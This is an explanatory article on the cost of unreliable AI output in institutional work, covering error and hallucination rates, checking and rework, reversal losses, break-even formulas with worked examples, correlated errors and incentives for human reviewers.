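# The cost of unreliable AI output in institutional work

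## Why a cheap AI output can become expensive later

The cost of unreliable AI output is what an institution loses when an AI system's work turns out to be wrong. Law firms, hospitals, insurers and software companies now use these systems for much of the drafting and decision-making that employees used to do. Most of the systems run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and generate documents, decisions or code on request.

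AI output is cheap to produce. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, compared models on tasks ranging from short questions to long professional assignments. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported an average cost per task of $6.25 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and $10.04 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Three weeks later, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that a newer OpenAI model matched Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost.

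The price of an AI draft covers only the drafting. Someone may still have to read it. If nobody does, or if the reader misses a mistake, the institution may have to withdraw the work months later, at a cost unrelated to the price of the draft.

### The life of an output

A clinic might use an AI system to prepare its bills. The system reads a doctor's notes on a patient's visit and assigns standard billing codes, which tell an insurer what treatment the clinic provided and therefore how much to pay. That set of codes is an *output*, meaning one finished piece of work from an AI system. Other examples are a court filing, a decision on an insurance claim and a change to a program.

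The *error rate*, *e*, is the share of AI outputs that, before anyone checks them, are wrong in a way that matters to the institution. A code for a longer consultation than the one that took place counts as an error, but a misspelt word in an internal note does not.

The clinic may then have an employee compare the codes with the notes. This is *checking*, which many papers call verification, and it means trying to find out whether an output is right before anyone relies on it. A clinic that cannot afford to check every output will use some form of *routing*, a rule that sends some outputs to a person and releases the rest. The *detection rate*, *d*, is the share of wrong outputs that checking catches. When the employee catches a wrong code, somebody corrects it, and this *rework* usually takes a few minutes.

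If no one catches an error in a bill, the insurer pays the bill, and it looks exactly like a correct one in the clinic's accounts. Then, perhaps a year later, an auditor pulls the file and finds that the notes do not support the code, and the insurer wants its money back. This is a *reversal*, the withdrawal, overturning or undoing of an output after someone has relied on it. The *loss on reversal*, *L*, is everything the clinic loses as a result, apart from trust: the repayment, the staff hours spent finding the record and answering the auditor, and possibly a penalty. A patient who paid a share of the inflated bill bears a *displaced cost*, one that falls on someone outside the institution that used the AI.

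To illustrate the delay with invented numbers, suppose the system codes 1,000 visits and gets 4% of them wrong. The employee checking the output corrects 30 of the 40 wrong sets of codes, and the other ten go out. An auditor who samples the files finds three of those ten. The clinic's *reversal rate*, the share of outputs that end in reversal, is then 0.3%, and a manager who takes that for the error rate underestimates it by a factor of about thirteen. The remaining seven errors may surface in the next audit, or never.

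Errors can also be *correlated*, meaning they occur together because many outputs come from the same model or rule. If the model misreads a phrase that the clinic's doctors use every day, it will misread the phrase in every file. An auditor who finds one such error has good reason to look for the rest.

Who finds the error depends on the kind of work. In a lawsuit, a judge or opposing lawyer looks up a citation and discovers that the case does not exist. In medical coding, an auditor compares the bill with the record. In insurance, the person whose claim the insurer refused has to appeal. In software, a failing test, a revert (a change that undoes an earlier one) or an outage reveals the error, sometimes within minutes.

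### The cost of quality

Manufacturers had this problem long before language models existed, and they developed a way to account for it. In "Total Quality Control", a 1956 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, the General Electric engineer Armand Feigenbaum argued that a firm should add up everything it spends because its products are or might be defective, and manage the total like any other cost. He sorted the spending into prevention, appraisal and failure. The usual version today splits failure by whether the defect is found inside or outside the firm.

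The categories carry over easily to office work. Prevention, which in a factory means training and better machinery, means choosing a better model, writing clearer instructions, providing access to the right records, and keeping the system away from work it does badly. Appraisal means checking the output. Failure inside the firm, which in a factory produces scrap, leads to rework. Failure outside the firm, which for a manufacturer leads to warranty claims and returned goods, leads to reversal and the resulting losses, including lost trust.

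Feigenbaum argued that spending on prevention saves money in two ways, because a firm with fewer defects spends less on failures and less on inspection. An institution that buys its AI from a vendor cannot easily follow this advice, because much of the prevention happens (or fails to happen) while the developer trains the model, and the buyer controls only what surrounds it. Cheap drafting also increases the number of outputs to inspect, and the cost of inspecting each one, mostly a person's time, does not fall with the price of computing.

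The scheme counts only the costs that reach the firm's books, a limitation that matters more for AI than it did for refrigerators. Undetected errors and displaced costs don't appear under any of its headings, so a firm with weak appraisal and customers who rarely question its work can record a low cost of quality.

### Why capable models still make errors

Language models now produce formally verified proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, but they still make mistakes on simple visual tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) includes tasks such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and even the best models get some of them wrong.

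One source of error is guessing. A language model generates plausible text, and it may do so even when it lacks the relevant fact. Training can teach it to decline, but a test that counts only correct answers encourages guessing, because a guess sometimes scores and a blank never does. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) warned about evaluations that reward guessing and introduced one that does not. A right answer raises the score, a wrong answer lowers it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. The current version has 3,000 questions, which models answer without search or other tools (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*).

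In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a "hallucination rate" on this test of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the correct one, and these results do not mean that more than half of the models' answers were false. Calculating how often a model is wrong overall also requires knowing how often it is right. Figures that Artificial Analysis published in October allow this calculation for three models.

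| Model | "Hallucination rate" | Right | Wrong | Declined or only partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% |

(The last row takes an extra step: the firm gives Opus a net score of 48, meaning the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, and the other figures follow from that and the 50% rate.)

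Opus answers more questions correctly than either Google model, but it also gives more than three times as many wrong answers as Carbon. The better choice for an institution depends on costs that the test does not measure. When Carbon declines a question, the gap is visible and a person has to spend time on it. A wrong guess from Opus looks like its other answers and gets passed along until someone notices the error. Opus may well be the better choice if mistakes are cheap to reverse, but Carbon is probably better if they are expensive, because it declines more often.

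These figures also change quickly, and they sometimes rise. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra. On the revised test that the firm adopted in October, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50%, and its successor's was nine points higher. An institution that has carefully measured its error rate with one model cannot assume that the rate will stay the same after an upgrade.

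The other source of error is inconsistency. Kelly and colleagues wrote 136 groups of four short questions and ran each question six times on 18 models. The questions in each group differ only in surface details such as names or layout. On the usual measure, how often a single try succeeds, the five best models scored 96% to 98%. Their average fell to 85.8% on a stricter measure, how often a model would get all four versions right on four tries each, or sixteen correct answers out of sixteen.

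Some of the drop in success over repeated tries is simple compounding. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on 97.8% of single tries. If its failures fell at random, it would succeed sixteen times in a row only about 70% of the time, but it did so 92.4% of the time, so its errors mostly recur on the same questions. Given four attempts at a question, it got at least one right 97.9% of the time, barely better than with one, so running it again hardly ever helps. Weaker models' results vary more from one try to the next, and across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time.

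Asking a different company's model may not help either, because errors can be correlated across developers. In one group of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models, which came from three developers, failed on the same version, while the other three versions caused little trouble.

Wrong answers can also be hard to recognise. Kelly and colleagues used an AI model to classify the failures, so their percentages are approximate, but in 40% of cases the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Anthropic's models expressed doubt in 39% of the cases they failed, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. A checker who looks only for obvious nonsense or expressions of doubt will miss many of these errors.

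Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with software tools. They found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much faster. The models they tested are older than those above, but their argument that accuracy hides costly differences between agents still applies. Suppose two agents each fail 5% of the time. If one always fails on the same recognisable kind of case, the institution can route those cases to a person and release the rest. If the other fails at random, the institution must check everything or accept the losses. Accuracy also hides how severe the failures are, since a badly formatted date and a deleted file each count as one failure.

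### Why a benchmark score is not an error rate at work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare models. Subtracting a model's score from 100 gives a misleading error rate, for several reasons.

Kelly and colleagues included a question only if at least one model on a trial panel had failed it, and they say their scores do not describe everyday queries. An office system can often search the firm's own files, which should make it guess less than a model working from memory. But it also has to handle contradictory records and incomplete instructions, which the benchmark leaves out. The error rate at work could therefore be lower or higher than the benchmark suggests.

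A benchmark score can depend more on the scoring rule than on the model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the leader on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, scored 33.2%. A task earns credit only if the answer meets all of its criteria, and each task has about 13. If the criteria were independent, a model that met each of them 92% of the time would score about the same. Whether the strict rule is right depends on the work. For a legal brief that cites one invented case, giving no credit for the rest is arguably quite realistic, and the version of the Harvey legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs uses the same rule.

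Even two measurements with the same name may have little to do with each other. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that the "hallucination rate" OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra was 4.2% at launch, dropped to 2% when the company republished its announcement, and then returned to 4.2%. On the independent test, the same model scored 50%. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's documentation gave barely any details of its test and omitted even the number of questions, so a buyer cannot reconcile the figures.

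To measure its own error rate, an institution needs someone competent to review a random sample of outputs slowly. Complaints and audits are not a substitute, because they reveal only the errors that somebody looked for.

It should do the same for its employees, because human work contains errors too. Kelly and colleagues also gave their questions to people, who had only pen and paper. On the questions kept for the final test, a single person answered 90.8% correctly, below the best models' single-try scores. The comparison is rough, and neither group was doing office work. The researchers picked questions that some model had failed, which counts against the models, and kept only those that at least three in four people had solved, which favours the people.

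People and models differed more in the kinds of mistakes they made than in the number. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects and reading text in pictures, where the models were weakest. An institution that replaces its clerks with a model will therefore get different errors, and reviewers who have learned where tired colleagues make mistakes may check the wrong parts of the model's work.

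The useful figure is the *break-even error rate*, the error rate at which AI work costs the same as the alternative, usually an employee who must be paid and supervised and who also makes errors.

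## How to calculate whether AI work still saves money

The break-even error rate is the rate at which AI work stops saving money. To find it, an institution compares the cost of producing the same output with and without AI, including the cost of mistakes. It can take labour and computing costs from its own accounts. Mistakes are harder to price because their costs arrive late and some are never found, so the comparison needs a formula.

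### The cost of one output

When an employee does the work, one output costs on average

H + h·q·L

*H* is the labour that goes into the output, and *h* is the employee's error rate, the counterpart to *e*. An error causes the loss on reversal, *L*, only if somebody finds it and undoes the output, which happens with probability *q*. The average cost of the employee's mistakes per output is therefore h·q·L.

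When an AI system does the work and a person checks it, one output costs on average

A + V + e·d·R + e·(1 − d)·q·L

*A* is the AI's running cost, and *V* is the cost of checking one output. A share *e* of the outputs is wrong. Checking catches a share *d* of those, and each one caught costs *R* to rework. The rest go out and cost *q*·*L* each on average. If nobody checks, *V* and *d* are both zero and the expression becomes *A* + *e*·*q*·*L*.

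The product q·L can be much smaller than L suggests. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, call it the "price of error" and work it out for medical diagnosis. They take a malpractice payout of $500,000 and put the chance that a wrong diagnosis leads to a lawsuit at about one in 1,500, which gives $333 per error. (They introduce the estimate as "about $1,000", three times what their arithmetic yields, so nobody should lean on it too hard.)

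The formula uses the same q and L for human and AI errors, but the true values often differ. For example, an invented court case is easier to expose than a weak argument. The formula also assumes that nobody checks the employee's work, which affects the result.

### A worked example

All the figures here are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| H | human labour per output | $60 |
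| h | human error rate | 2% |
| A | AI running cost per output | $1 |
| V | checking one output | $15 |
| d | share of wrong outputs that checking catches | 80% |
| R | rework on a caught error | $60 |
| q | chance that an uncaught error is later reversed | 50% |
| L | loss on reversal | $2,000 |

An uncaught error costs q·L = $1,000 on average. Human work therefore costs 60 + 0.02 × 1,000 = $80 per output. Unchecked AI work costs 1 + 1,000e. Checked AI work costs 16 + e × (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 1,000) = 16 + 248e.

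| AI error rate | Unchecked AI | Checked AI | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $11 | $18 | $80 |
| 5% | $51 | $28 | $80 |
| 15% | $151 | $53 | $80 |
| 30% | $301 | $90 | $80 |

Two break-even error rates separate the three options. The *checking threshold* is the rate above which checking pays for itself. Setting the unchecked and checked costs equal and solving for e gives

checking threshold = V / (d·(q·L − R))

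which here is 15 / 752, or about 2%. The *human threshold* is the rate above which an employee is cheaper than checked AI:

human threshold = (H + h·q·L − A − V) / (d·R + (1 − d)·q·L)

which here is 64 / 248, or about 26%. So the institution should release the AI's work unchecked if fewer than about 2% of outputs are wrong, check it if the rate lies between 2% and 26%, and give the work to an employee above that.

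If only the loss on reversal changes, the same system belongs somewhere else.

| Loss on reversal | Release unchecked | Check | Give to an employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | below 10% | 10% to 50% | above 50% |
| $2,000 | below 2% | 2% to 26% | above 26% |
| $20,000 | below 0.2% | 0.2% to 12% | above 12% |

An AI system that gets 15% of its outputs wrong costs about a third less than an employee when a reversal costs $2,000 ($53 per output against $80). When a reversal costs $20,000, the system is more expensive than the employee even with checking ($323 per output against $260).

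### Which terms matter

The running cost, A, hardly matters. It drops out of the checking threshold, and raising it tenfold, to $10, lowers the human threshold only from 26% to 22%. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that an institution automating meaningful work should usually buy the most capable model, because errors will probably cost far more than computing.

The assumption about rework also matters little. The example assumes that an employee starts from scratch after finding an error, though a bad draft often contains something usable. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a theoretical model of a worker who can hand tasks to an AI, and its results barely change when redoing a task takes 80% of the full effort. In the example, the same reduction moves the human threshold by one percentage point.

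Whether checking saves money depends heavily on its cost relative to doing the work. If checking cost $59 instead of $15, the two thresholds would meet at about 8% and checking would never be the cheapest option. The institution would have to choose between using the AI's output unchecked and not using the AI. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) reports a similar result from tests of AI tools on six kinds of document work from regulated finance. A tool that extracts fields from a document can save money even if a person reviews everything, but one that makes judgements cannot, because checking a judgement costs nearly as much as making it.

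The human threshold also depends on whether anyone checks the employee's work. As L grows without limit, the threshold falls towards h / (1 − d), which is 10% in the example. Checked AI would therefore cost less than the employee even if it made almost five times as many errors, however serious the consequences, but only because the AI has a checker and the employee does not. If a colleague also checks the employee's work, for the same $15 and with the same 80% success rate, human work costs $116 instead of $260 when L is $20,000, and the human threshold drops from 12% to about 5%. A business case that compares checked AI with unchecked staff may therefore credit the AI with savings that come from checking.

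An institution that doesn't know its losses from errors can use the formula to calculate how much an uncaught error would have to cost to cancel the saving. For unchecked AI, this is (H − A) / (e − h). Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls it the break-even defect cost and calculates it for an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got it right. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. The AI saved 11.5 minutes per task but added 24.5 wrong answers per hundred, so it saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct, and few consulting errors that reach a client can be corrected that quickly.

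Lijo also relaxes the assumption that V and d are fixed, since a checker who reads for longer catches more errors. The chance of having found an error after V minutes becomes 1 − exp(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If the checker knows the error rate and minimises total time, a better model shortens the checking but doesn't reduce the share of drafts that pass with an uncaught error, until the model is so good that checking stops. That share is about 0.85% when κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an uncaught error adds 600 minutes.

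Before skipping the checks, an institution needs evidence that the error rate is below the checking threshold. By a standard statistical rule that Lijo applies, being 95% confident of this takes a run of consecutive error-free audits roughly equal to three divided by the threshold. That is about 150 outputs in the worked example, and nearly 1,600 if L is $20,000.

### What an average hides

The formula gives an average cost, but the same average can come from very different patterns of yearly costs. Suppose an institution releases 10,000 unchecked outputs a year, and 2% are wrong in the long run. If the errors are independent, about 200 outputs are wrong each year, give or take 30. With the example's costs, AI work costs about $210,000 a year, compared with $800,000 for employees, so the institution saves about $590,000 every year.

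If the errors are fully correlated, the model either gets everything right in a given year or misreads something that appears in every file. An error rate of 2% can then mean no wrong outputs for 49 years and 10,000 in the fiftieth. The institution saves $790,000 a year for 49 years and loses $9.2 million in the last. The total saving over fifty years is the same, $29.5 million, but the bad year could come earlier. If it has a 2% chance of happening in any year, there is about one chance in five that it happens within the first twelve, before the accumulated savings can cover the loss.

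Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes, and a little correlation goes a long way. If ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two of n outputs, the standard deviation of the yearly number of errors (a measure of how widely it swings) is

√(n·e·(1 − e)·(1 + (n − 1)·ρ))

This is 14 errors with no correlation and 1,400 with full correlation. With ρ at 0.01, a correlation far too weak to notice by comparing files, it is 141.

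Correlation also raises q towards one, because an auditor who finds a pattern reopens every file that shares it. The bad year in the example could then cost close to $20 million. The rule about clean audits fails as well, because it assumes independent errors. An institution that sampled 150 outputs in any of the 49 good years would find nothing wrong and conclude that it could stop looking. Continued sampling helps. A few outputs a week reveal little about scattered errors but would expose a shared one almost immediately, before it spread through the year's work.

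Shared errors can begin with a model upgrade, a redesigned form or a change in the kind of case coming in. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models such a change as a hidden state of the system. When the state worsens, the same confidence score carries a higher risk of error, so a routing rule that was safe last month lets more bad work through this month even though nobody has changed it. The insurer Chubb warns clients in its guide to AI risk that "errors replicate across transactions" and that losses may become more correlated. The concern is greater when many institutions depend on one supplier. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, cited by Tom's Hardware, thinks insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a single upstream failure that causes a thousand losses at once.

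When a second AI system checks the first, d is lower if the two tend to fail together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents built on the same model, which made ten agents worth about 1.4 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from different suppliers and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Those figures probably exaggerate the problem for office work, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction and because the models are old. Still, an institution that multiplies two models' error rates as if their errors were independent will overestimate its protection.

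L is an average too, and an L of $2,000 may average many reversals at $200 and a rare one at $100,000. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate limit that an agent must meet. Otherwise, an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still get a good average score.

### When errors surface late

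L depends on when somebody finds the error. A wrong price in a draft contract takes a few minutes to fix before signature but requires a renegotiation afterwards. Over time, other work comes to depend on the output, deadlines for correcting it pass, and the people who remember the case leave. An error in a rule also keeps producing wrong outputs until someone notices.

The table of thresholds shows the effect of delay if its rows are read as the same job at three points in time. Suppose an error costs $500 to reverse in the first week, $2,000 after a year and $20,000 once it has spread into other records. An institution that learns of its errors within a week can skip checking at any error rate below 10%. If it learns of them only after they have spread, it should check everything when the error rate is above 0.2%. Delay can also help the institution, because some errors become too old for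 anyone to challenge, which lowers q while L is rising.

Until errors are discovered, the accounts overstate the savings from AI. Suppose that 10% of unchecked AI outputs are wrong and reversals take more than a year. In the first year, the institution pays $1 per output instead of $60 and records a saving of $590,000 on 10,000 outputs. The errors in those outputs will eventually cost $1 million. Even after counting the reversals that employees' own errors would have caused, the institution is $210,000 worse off than if it had never bought the system. By the time it discovers this, it may have extended the system to other departments.

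### Costs that fall on other people

The formula counts only what the institution pays, not costs that fall on others. Zellinger and Thomson estimate that a wrong diagnosis costs the institution $333 because a lawsuit rarely follows, but that figure excludes the cost of the patient's illness. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that insufficiently checked AI work passes costs on to judges, teachers, clients, colleagues and others who must correct or reject it.

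A displaced cost, unlike L, does not depend on q. A patient who pays too much loses money whether or not an auditor finds the mistake. Including such costs means adding an amount D to the cost of each uncaught error, without multiplying D by q. If D is $500 in the worked example, the checking threshold falls from 2% to 1.3%. At an error rate of 1.6%, an institution therefore saves money by not checking but raises the total cost to itself and others.

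Like cost-of-quality accounts, the formula flatters an institution whose errors go unnoticed. If q is 5% instead of 50%, checking does not pay in the example until 47% of outputs are wrong. A calculation that recommends no checks may only have established that nobody else is looking. (Lost trust, which the formula also leaves out, can change the answer.)

### Published cost models

OpenAI's GDPval calculation is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how quickly the apparent savings from AI shrink when somebody has to read the output. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to write realistic tasks from their own jobs, then had other experts compare work by models and people without being told which was which. On average, an expert took 404 minutes to do a task, worth $361 in wages, and 109 minutes to assess a model's version.

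Before accounting for quality, GPT-5 was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper than the experts. The researchers then assumed that an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the task from scratch if the result is not good enough. In the symbols used here, the cost is A + V + (1 − w)·H, where *w* is the model's win rate, the share of outputs that graders preferred to the human version. At GPT-5's win rate of 39%, this approach was 1.12 times faster and 1.18 times cheaper than the experts working alone. If the expert keeps trying until the model succeeds, it is 1.39 times faster and 1.63 times cheaper.

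This is the checked-AI formula with perfect detection, full rework and no human errors. Patwardhan and colleagues say they left out the review of human work, the chance that the human version is also bad, and the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures catastrophic, or fewer than two in every hundred outputs. The single-try method saves about $55 per task, but if reviewers missed one catastrophic output in five, that saving would disappear if each missed one cost around $15,000.

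In another respect the calculation is too harsh, because many of the losing outputs were usable and would have needed only light repair. Lijo therefore puts the speed-up from a single try between 1.12 and 3.56 times, depending on how long a failed draft takes to fix. Even a perfect model that worked instantly could not exceed a speed-up of 3.7 times, because the 109 minutes of review would remain. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, gives a win rate of 70.9% for the later GPT-5.2. With GPT-5's times, and if the two rates count the same thing, that would give a single try a speed-up of about 1.75 times.

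*The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) divides the work into steps instead of finished outputs. Each step the AI takes alone has a small unit cost, each step sent to a person has a larger one, and each mistake the AI makes alone adds a penalty, λ, which corresponds to q·L. Letting the AI do more lowers the cost of human attention but raises the cost of penalties.

Pal and Bhattacharya tested the approach on the records of 251,734 purchases at a multinational company. Under one of their routing rules, 72.2% of steps could run without a person, but only 49.6% of whole purchases could, because a single difficult step requires a person. This distinction matters when filling in the formula, because e refers to finished outputs. If a task has six steps and the AI gets each right 95% of the time, independently, about 26% of the finished outputs contain a mistake. The test used a simple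 simulated agent that picked the most common next step, and it counted any departure from what employees had done as a mistake, so its results describe the workflow more than any AI system. Pal and Bhattacharya never give λ a value in dollars, and they acknowledge that a real deployment would need a more direct measure of what errors cost.

The Total Cost of AI Error, a framework Singh proposed in 2026, starts from the observation that individual tasks get faster while profit margins hardly move. It adds up a "Verification Tax" for labour moved from production to auditing, a "Containment Cost" for finding and repairing incidents, and a "Liability Premium" for expected regulatory and reputational damage. These correspond roughly to V, to R plus part of L, and to the rest of L plus lost trust. For an illustrative medium-sized American bank, the total exceeds 35% of gross labour savings under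 central assumptions and 100% in the worst case. The worked example gives a similar figure, about a third, for checked AI with a 2% error rate. But Singh's framework counts only the AI's failures and has no counterpart to h. In the example, the employee's own errors cost $20 per output, about as much as checking and AI errors together.

The evidence for the bank's containment cost comes from a study of operational losses, meaning losses from failed processes, systems or outside events such as fraud. In *Does AI Cause Higher Operational Losses at Banks?*, Mihov and McLemore (2025) estimate that a 10% increase in a bank's AI investment would raise its quarterly losses by 4%, with the worst effects where risk management is weak. In their full paper, *AI and Operational Losses* (2025), they trace the losses to both small, frequent incidents and rare, severe ones. The study measures AI investment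 by the share of employees with AI skills, so it covers far more than language models, and banks that hire such people may differ from others in ways that also affect losses. It supports budgeting for AI-related losses, but it cannot supply an error rate or a value of L for any particular kind of work.

Whether checking saves money depends heavily on the assumed cost of an error. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) assumes that 3% of automated acts are wrong and that each error costs twice the human handling it avoided. In the worked example, an uncaught error costs about 17 times the human labour. If it cost only twice the labour, checking would not save money until 31% of outputs were wrong. Even at that lower cost per error, supervision and mistakes together absorb between 11.5% and 59% of gross savings, depending on the scenario.

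The same model counts saved hours as money only if the institution spends less as a result, for instance by not replacing someone who leaves. Most business cases skip this condition. In the model's central scenario, the system pays for itself in cash once about 36% of the net saving turns into lower spending, but in its conservative scenario it never does. An institution whose employees fill the freed time with other tasks should therefore value H at what those tasks are worth, which may be less than the employees' wages.

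### The quantities that few people measure

Institutions can find A on an invoice and estimate H from the payroll, but they seldom collect the other numbers the formula needs.

The error rate depends on the standard used to review the output. *One note in three* (2026) examined AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and write the notes. The share of notes flagged as faulty rose from 28% to 97% when the researchers changed only the standard of review. Both figures are correct, but e should include only the errors that matter to the institution.

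A wrong value for e can waste a lot of time even when every other figure is right. Lijo had an AI system review financial briefs drafted by another AI, and told it how much time a check would take and how much a missed error would waste. The true error rate was 30%. When told the correct rate, the system let no wrong figures through. When told 3%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. Based on the times in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes of damage.

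Most models assume a value for d. *READY or Not* (2026), which tests rules for deciding when an AI agent may act alone, finds that lowering the assumed success rate of human reviewers from 90% to 80% raises the average share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI review in the American food-assistance programme, splits d into two rates. It assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect and that a person corrects 80% of those flagged, so d is only 64% even for errors the AI could detect.

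The formula also assumes that checking never does harm, but some automatic checks do. In *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026), models re-examined their own answers to financial questions. After a generic instruction to verify, the revised answers met 8.1% of the requirements that the first drafts had missed, but failed 6.7% of those the drafts had met. At these rates, checking makes a draft worse on average if it already meets more than about 55% of its requirements. With the best method in the study, these figures were 14.6% and 2.1%, which raises the break-even point to about 87%. An institution can account for this by adding a term for correct outputs that checking spoils. If checking spoiled 1% of them in the worked example and nobody noticed, the checking threshold would rise from 2% to 3.3%.

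Ahuja's tests show that V can be measured. They measure how much of a tool's output a person must inspect to keep the remaining errors below 1%. When the tool gave no indication of its confidence, a person had to inspect all of its output. When the tool had to cite its sources and state how sure it was, the share fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Ahuja notes that companies rarely measure this. Workers may also check less than the institution assumes, which makes V look low and d look high.

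The human error rate gets even less attention. Lijo reviewed the best-known experiments on AI and productivity and could calculate a break-even defect cost only for the study of consultants, because it was the only one that both found speed and quality moving in opposite directions and reported quality as an error rate.

Least is known about q and L. In *Mapping the unknown*, Alfi and Cone (2026) write for the consultancy Oxford Economics that nobody knows the true financial impact of AI incidents, because no consistent system exists for tracking them. An institution can estimate L from its own records if it logs each reversal with the date of the original output, the hours staff spent on the reversal and the money paid out. The dates also show how long errors take to surface. Estimating q also requires reviewing a random sample of released outputs, similar to the review that measures e.

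## What checking costs and why people do too little of it

The employee decides how closely to read a finished-looking draft, although the formula treats the cost of checking, V, and the detection rate, d, as numbers that the institution sets. The employee makes the effort of checking, while the institution bears most of the loss if an error gets through, so they will often disagree about when to stop.

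Checking also has no obvious end. In Wilkins's *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (2026), Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that people usually know when something they are making is finished, but a checker does not know whether an error exists, where it might be or what it might look like. A checker who finds nothing may have read a correct draft carefully or a faulty one carelessly. Tiredness makes careless reading more likely. In The Work Forward's *AI Brain Fry*, a heavy user of AI describes skimming its responses by early afternoon and missing mistakes that would have been obvious an hour earlier. A timesheet would show the same V for this tired checking, but d would be lower.

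### The worker's choice

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* shows that people may check too little even if they are never tired or careless. In its model, a worker can do a task by hand or give it to an AI system. Workers who use the AI then choose how much effort, from 0 to 1, to spend checking the result, and redo the task by hand if they find an error. Workers differ in how well they spot the AI's errors (α) and how efficiently they do the task themselves (β).

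If *p* is the chance that the finished task is right and *c* is the worker's total effort, the payoffs are

worker: b·p − ℓ·(1 − p) − c

institution: B·p − M·(1 − p) − ξ·c

A correct result is worth *b* to the worker and *B* to the institution, while a wrong one means losses of *ℓ* and *M*, respectively. The institution bears only a share *ξ* of the worker's effort, for instance through pay. Each worker knows all the probabilities and picks the option with the highest personal payoff, which may not be the best one for the institution.

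In the paper's default example, the worker gains 8 from a correct result and loses 6 from a wrong one, while the institution gains 14 or loses 12. The institution also bears 30% of the effort. The worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI 65%. Doing the task by hand takes 5·(1 − β) in effort, and the AI's work takes none.

Take a worker with β = 0.5, for whom the task costs 2.5 in effort, and who cannot spot AI errors at all.

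| | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2.0 | 0.75 × 14 − 0.25 × 12 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 6.75 |
| AI, unchecked | 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1 | 0.65 × 14 − 0.35 × 12 = 4.9 |

The AI gets one more task in ten wrong than the worker does. The worker loses 1.4 from those extra errors but gains 2.5 from the saved effort, while the institution loses 2.6 and gains only 0.75. The worker therefore hands over every task, and the institution ends up worse off than before it bought the AI.

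A worker who can spot errors behaves differently. In the same example, a worker who puts in checking effort s detects errors at a rate of 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), and each unit of effort lowers the worker's payoff by one unit. The results for other workers with β = 0.5 follow from these definitions.

| Skill at spotting errors (α) | Worker's choice | AI errors caught | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
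|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI, unchecked | 0% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | AI, checked | 23% | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | AI, checked | 40% | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| 1 | AI, checked | 58% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

Below an α of about 0.18, the worker doesn't check at all. Between 0.18 and about 0.37, the worker checks, but so lightly that the institution would still be better off without AI. An institution that only asks whether staff review AI output would count workers who check this lightly as a success.

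### Sudden switches

In the model, a worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks handed to AI, so the best share is always none or all. For workers who cannot spot errors, the switch comes at β = 0.72. The institution gets about 7.1 from a worker slightly more efficient than that, who does everything by hand, and 4.9 from one slightly less efficient, who hands over everything unchecked.

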